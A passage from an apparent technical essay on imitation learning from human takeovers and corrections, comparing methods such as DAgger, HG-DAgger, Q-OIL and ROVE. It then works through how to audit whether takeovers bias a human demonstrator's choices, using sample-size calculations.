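With enough data and enough rounds, at least one version of the imitator has a total cost at most *uT*ε above the demonstrator's, plus a constant. ε is the lowest error rate that any single policy of the imitator's type could achieve across all the situations collected, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes every action after it. If she can correct a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to *T*. But *u* can be as large as *T* if one mistake can spoil the whole task, and the guarantee is then no better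 than before.

The theory assumes the demonstrator is fair, in that her choice depends only on the situation. It also assumes that, even when she is not in control, she can say what she would do.

### Letting the person take the wheel

That is hard to do in a moving car. If the car carries out only the imitator's actions, the demonstrator turns a wheel that has no effect. DAgger can also carry out her actions at random times, but then the car seems to respond late. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) argues that people change their behaviour under these conditions and give worse labels. It cites aviation, where pilots tend to overcorrect when they sense that an automatic system has reduced their control.

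In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), a person watches the imitator, takes control when she thinks the situation is unsafe and keeps it until she decides to hand it back. Only her actions while in control become new training labels. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't suit tasks in which people can't spot danger and react quickly.

In the experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from 10,000 demonstration labels and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. Each trained imitator then drove a real car for roughly a kilometre with simulated obstacles.

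| Training method | Collisions | Times off the road |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1 | 6 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 |

Kelly and colleagues warn that this is too little driving to be conclusive. A kilometre without a collision is compatible with a true rate of up to about three collisions per kilometre. The experiment also doesn't test their assumption that people label better with uninterrupted control, because the methods differ in which situations receive labels as well as in how people give them.

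The timing of the interventions was also useful. The imitator consisted of several neural networks, and the researchers recorded how much these disagreed each time the person took over. They set a threshold at the average of the last quarter of those records. In simulation, imitators that started in situations above the threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it. A designer could therefore use interventions to decide when the machine should defer, even without training it to copy what the person did next.

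### Correcting a video

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, tested DAgger's way of labelling with ten students at Berkeley, who taught a robot arm to push one object clear of a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained one robot with 40 more demonstrations and another with corrections to 40 of its own attempts. To correct an attempt, the student watched it on video at half speed and used a mouse to mark what the arm should have done. Robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded about 60 per cent of the time, and those trained partly on corrections about 40 per cent.

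The students made their corrections after the fact, without anyone taking control of the arm, so this is evidence about labelling and not about takeovers. They couldn't see what their corrections would have done, and they seem to have found this difficult. Five of them later tried to reproduce with the mouse what they had done with the controller. The correlation between the two was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

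The robots' attempts also led to awkward positions that needed complicated recoveries, which are harder to learn. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the poor labels.

Laskey and colleagues prove that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. In their example, the imitator can only learn to always turn left or always turn right, and left is better. If unlucky early demonstrations teach it to turn right, the demonstrator labels the first junction "left" on every later attempt. But she labels the next two "right", because that is the best choice once the imitator has turned right at the first. Each attempt therefore adds two "right" labels and one "left", so the imitator never switches to turning left.

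A more flexible imitator could learn both answers. In simulations of 100 simple mazes, DAgger did better than training on demonstrations when the imitator was a simple linear model, and about as well when it was flexible.

### When takeovers beat demonstrations

Takeovers did better in an experiment where people actually took control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020), operators watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and took over by moving a smartphone. The arm had to thread a rod through a ring or put a pod into a coffee machine. Operators began with 30 demonstrations, then added either interventions or complete demonstrations. Both additions contained about the same number of human-controlled steps. The table shows how often the trained arm succeeded.

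| Data added to the first 30 demonstrations | Threading (1 operator) | Coffee machine (3 operators) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Complete demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| Interventions, as in HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Interventions and the arm's own steps, weighted equally | 87.3% | 87.5% |

Copying interventions worked about as well as copying demonstrations. The large improvement came from also training on the steps that the arm took by itself, with interventions making up half of each training batch. Mandlekar and colleagues reason that people take over at the hardest points, such as inserting the pod, so the extra weight on interventions teaches the imitator to get past them. The arm's own steps keep its behaviour from changing too much elsewhere. When the researchers applied this weighting to the threading data collected for HG-DAgger, the success rate again reached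 87.3 per cent, so better data can't explain the improvement.

One task had a single operator and the other had three, so the results may not hold for other people. They also measure task success, not how closely the arm's behavior resembles the operator's. Training on the arm's own steps reinforces its existing behavior, which may not help if the aim is to reproduce how one particular person acts.

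### Corrections little better than the robot's own actions

In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues described earlier, people tended to intervene when a robot arm's progress had stalled, and they acted less efficiently than in demonstrations. The eight participants produced 24 runs with about 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled roughly 40,000 of those steps.

In 83 per cent of the stretches that people controlled, the arm advanced more slowly than a well-trained reference robot would have from the same starting point. The person's action was better than the one the robot was about to take in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. As with the earlier comparison, these scores may be unfair to people who followed a different strategy.

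Teegavarapu and colleagues used the finding about stalled progress to build a simulated helper for testing training methods. It usually intervenes when the robot's progress has fallen over the past nine steps. They ranked six methods by final success rate, and the ranking was the same with this helper as with four real people. Helpers that intervened at random or in response to single bad actions produced different rankings, and the ones that responded to single bad actions made HG-DAgger look better than it is. Anyone who compares methods using simulated helpers should therefore check them against real people.

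With their training method, Q-OIL, the robot learns mainly by trial and error from a reward for finishing the task, rather than by treating corrections as right answers. It keeps two estimates of how much reward each action will lead to. The task estimate counts only the reward for finishing. The optimistic estimate adds a small bonus to every step the person controlled, and the robot uses it to choose what to try. A weak additional term pulls the robot towards copying the person.

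The optimistic estimate uses the task estimate for the value of whatever follows a step, which keeps the bonus from spreading to the steps before a takeover. Suppose finishing is worth 1, the bonus is 0.025 per step, the person controls 20 steps, and each step further into the future counts 1 per cent less. With a single estimate, the action just before the takeover would gain about 0.45, although it was probably one of the actions that made the takeover necessary, and the robot would learn that getting stuck is rewarded.

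As people intervene less often, steps with a bonus make up a shrinking share of the data, and the two estimates converge. Bad corrections can therefore slow the robot down, but they should have little effect on what it ends up learning.

In tests with four people, two simulated tasks and six methods, Q-OIL succeeded most often. HG-DAgger did worse, apparently because it relied too heavily on imperfect corrections. When one person supervised a real robot arm on three tasks, Q-OIL's success rates were 10 to 50 per cent higher than those of the other methods, and it required almost 30 per cent less work from the person.

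The most striking comparison was on a task in which two-armed robots had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. A robot trained with Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts, while one that combined trial and error with copying never succeeded. The success rates for pouring coffee beans from a test tube were 70 and 30 per cent, but with only ten attempts each, a difference that large would occur by chance about 18 per cent of the time.

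In simulations with a flawless helper, methods that copied corrections performed about as well as Q-OIL. Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest helpers.

The sample was only eight people, who watched the robot throughout and intervened without being asked. Someone who responds to a takeover request may have been looking elsewhere, which would probably make her first actions worse. But the request would also alert her to a problem before the robot had visibly stalled. Nobody has yet repeated the measurements with requested takeovers.

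Q-OIL also trains robots to complete a task rather than to imitate people. The trained robots often preferred other actions to the ones people had shown them, which is fine if the peg ends up in the hole. A program meant to write like the sales representative has no comparable reward to learn from.

### Methods that trust every correction

Some methods rely much more heavily on corrections. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) assume that people's actions are optimal. Their robot learns to value the person's action at +1 and its own interrupted action at −1. If the corrections were as mixed in quality as those in the Q-OIL study, this would rank the worse action higher in roughly 30 to 48 per cent of cases. The assumption may do less harm in the tasks they chose, such as following a person or stopping when someone steps in the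 way, because the right action is usually obvious. They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot in 15 minutes each.

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025) applies each human correction to predicted situations as well as the current one. Software forecasts a simulated car's path over the next ten steps, about one second, and shows it to the supervisor. If she intervenes, the method assumes that her action is also better than the car's at each of the next four predicted positions.

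This worked well with a real person supervising. The imitator completed 76 per cent of its test drives after 10,000 training steps, 2,900 of them under human control. The next best method completed 46 per cent. The forecast may have contributed, since it lets the person anticipate trouble, which makes late interventions less likely.

However, a wrong correction now produces several wrong labels, so the method depends even more on its assumption that the person always knows and gives the best correction. Even a correct action is right only for a short time. In tests where a program replaced the person, extending corrections much beyond four steps reduced the benefit and then reversed it.

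### Leaving out the first seconds

If people act badly just after a takeover, the simplest remedy is to discard the data from that period. *ROVE* (2026), which describes a training method for humanoid robots, gives a good reason to try this. When the robot was about to fail, a supervisor paused it, and an operator in a virtual-reality headset matched their pose to the robot's before taking over. Even skilled operators then hesitated, pulled the hands back or needed time to adapt before they made progress.

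Robots trained with HG-DAgger learned to hesitate as well. In both tasks, erasing a whiteboard and putting bread into a toaster, they did worse than robots trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE ends this "adaptation stage" when the operator begins to make steady progress, rather than after a fixed number of seconds. It attaches a large penalty to that moment, so the steps leading up to it get low scores. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent on the whiteboard task and from 57 to 87 per cent on the toaster task. Only part of this improvement comes from better handling of the adaptation stage, because ROVE also learned from videos of people doing the tasks.

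Cutting the start of a takeover can remove useful data. In a car, the first seconds may contain the emergency braking that the imitator most needs to learn. If the imitator queries the demonstrator one step at a time, the cut leaves no labels, while longer handovers, such as LazyDAgger's, leave some. The cut also removes only problems that fade with time. For example, a representative who finishes an offer because the program began one will still be writing the wrong kind of letter a minute later.

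### Recording who did what, and when

A log should contain the query record, the time since each takeover, and anything else that could have affected the person, such as whether she was watching. An imitator can then learn that people act differently two seconds after a takeover than 20 seconds after.

It also helps to record how late the person was. Zhu and colleagues asked people to grade each of their interventions from 1, for a prompt response to a minor mistake, to 4, for one that came too late to prevent a crash. People can assign these grades once all the driving is done. The training method learns what to avoid by comparing stretches of driving that led to an intervention with stretches that didn't, taking the grades into account.

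On a simulated motorway, the resulting imitator crashed or left the road in 34 per cent of drives, compared with 85 per cent for HG-DAgger. When the researchers used the promptness they had asked for in advance instead of people's grades, the figure rose to 58 per cent. At a simulated junction the benefit was much smaller, 40 per cent against 45. The grades show which situations to avoid, but not what the driver would have done had she been driving from the start.

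No one can establish that from a log alone, because an imitator trained only on takeovers has almost no examples of the demonstrator continuing her own work.

### Rewinding and rewriting

The person could also go back to before the machine went wrong. A driver in a simulator could restart from just before the car drifted off course and show how to stay on the road instead of how to avoid the tree. The representative could delete the program's opening with one click and write her own. Going back isn't possible in a real car, or after the program has sent the letter.

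Rewriting spares the writer the effort of deleting a bad opening, but she has still read it and it may influence her. In the experiments on standardised tests, opinions shifted even among people who had accepted none of the assistant's words. People will also rewrite the openings they dislike most and keep the rest, so the rewritten letters are not a random sample. The log should record each deletion, since it is good evidence that the writer would not have chosen the program's words herself.

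### Giving doubtful labels less weight

Another option is to give labels less weight instead of discarding them. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) describes earlier work that weights each correction by how well the robot's current model of the person can explain it. An accidental jerk of the arm fits no sensible goal, so it gets little weight.

This could backfire with an unfair demonstrator. If the representative goes along with the program's half-finished offer, her words are close to what the program predicted, and the label gets a high weight. If she ignores the offer and writes what she normally would, her words may match the prediction poorly, and the label may get a low weight. The method would then give more weight to the labels that the program influenced most.

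Weighting by time since the takeover avoids this, but has the same limits as leaving out the first seconds. Weighting by results, as ROVE does, requires a measure of success.

### Treating a correction as guidance

A correction can be informative even if it isn't the best possible action. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) turns corrections into comparisons between pairs of robot behaviours and uses them to estimate how highly the person rates each behaviour. The person's action therefore only has to improve on the robot's.

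Even that was true of only 52 to 70 per cent of the corrections in the Q-OIL study. A comparison also requires a rejected alternative. When the representative changes "a discount" to "a refund", she shows that she prefers the refund. But if she only continues "we would like to offer you", she has rejected nothing, so we can't learn from a comparison that she wouldn't have made an offer at all.

### Keeping some uninterrupted work

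Only letters that the representative writes from start to finish show directly how she works without the program. The program could leave her one complaint in ten, chosen at random so that she doesn't get only the easy ones. These letters can't replace takeover data, because they don't show how to recover from the program's mistakes.

Mixing the two kinds of data without a query record would waste much of the benefit. In the earlier invented example, 25 per cent of letters offered a discount after the writer's own opening and 55 per cent after a machine's. If one label in ten comes from uninterrupted letters, an imitator that can't tell the two kinds apart learns a single rate of 52 per cent, while one that has the record can learn both rates.

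The program could then write its own letters at the 25 per cent rate. For the reasons given earlier, this is right only if she chooses by taste and not because of information the program doesn't have.

### An audit of one decision

Keeping some uninterrupted work also lets an auditor check whether takeovers change what the demonstrator does. Suppose the representative offers a discount about half the time after writing "To make up for the delay". In one group of letters, she writes that opening herself. In the other, the program writes the same words in reply to an equivalent complaint, with enough details changed that she doesn't recognise it, and she takes over from there. The auditor compares how often she offers a discount in each group.

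For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two shares, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

letters. For 50 and 55 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560. It would be sensible to plan for 1,600, since some letters will be unusable. Smaller differences soon become impractical to detect.

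| Difference from 50 per cent | Letters per group | Working days for both groups, at 20 letters a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 380 | 38 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 156 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 980 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 3,900 |

Several representatives could share the work, but the audit would then measure their average. It would also need more letters in total, because letters by the same person tend to resemble one another.

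Suppose the auditor collects 1,600 letters per group and finds a discount in exactly half of each. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference still extends 3.5 points in each direction. If the true rate in her own letters is 50 per cent, the rate after the program's opening could be 53.5 per cent, which would make a discount 7 per cent more likely. That may be acceptable for a single decision.

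The audit gives very little information about a long task. It can't rule out the worst case described earlier, in which an increase of 7 per cent at each of 100 steps would make a course of events about 870 times as likely. The earlier limit for 500 steps, an increase of about 0.14 per cent at each, is a difference of 0.07 percentage points here. To detect it, the auditor would need around eight million letters per group, and would have learned about only one of the 500 decisions.

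The result also applies only to the program as it was during the audit. A later version may write more persuasive openings, or the representative may come to trust the program more and read less carefully.

An auditor can avoid multiplying these limits by comparing whole tasks. The company would randomly assign each complaint either to the representative alone or to the program with takeovers, and readers would check the finished letters. This comparison includes any effects that build up over the course of a letter, and it works well for common outcomes such as discounts.

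Comparing a takeover group with letters the representative handles alone works badly for rare, serious errors. Suppose the representative alone approves a forbidden refund once in 10,000 letters. A group of 1,600 letters will most likely contain no such refund. If the takeover group contains none either, its true rate could still be as high as 0.19 per cent, almost 19 times the representative's rate when working alone.
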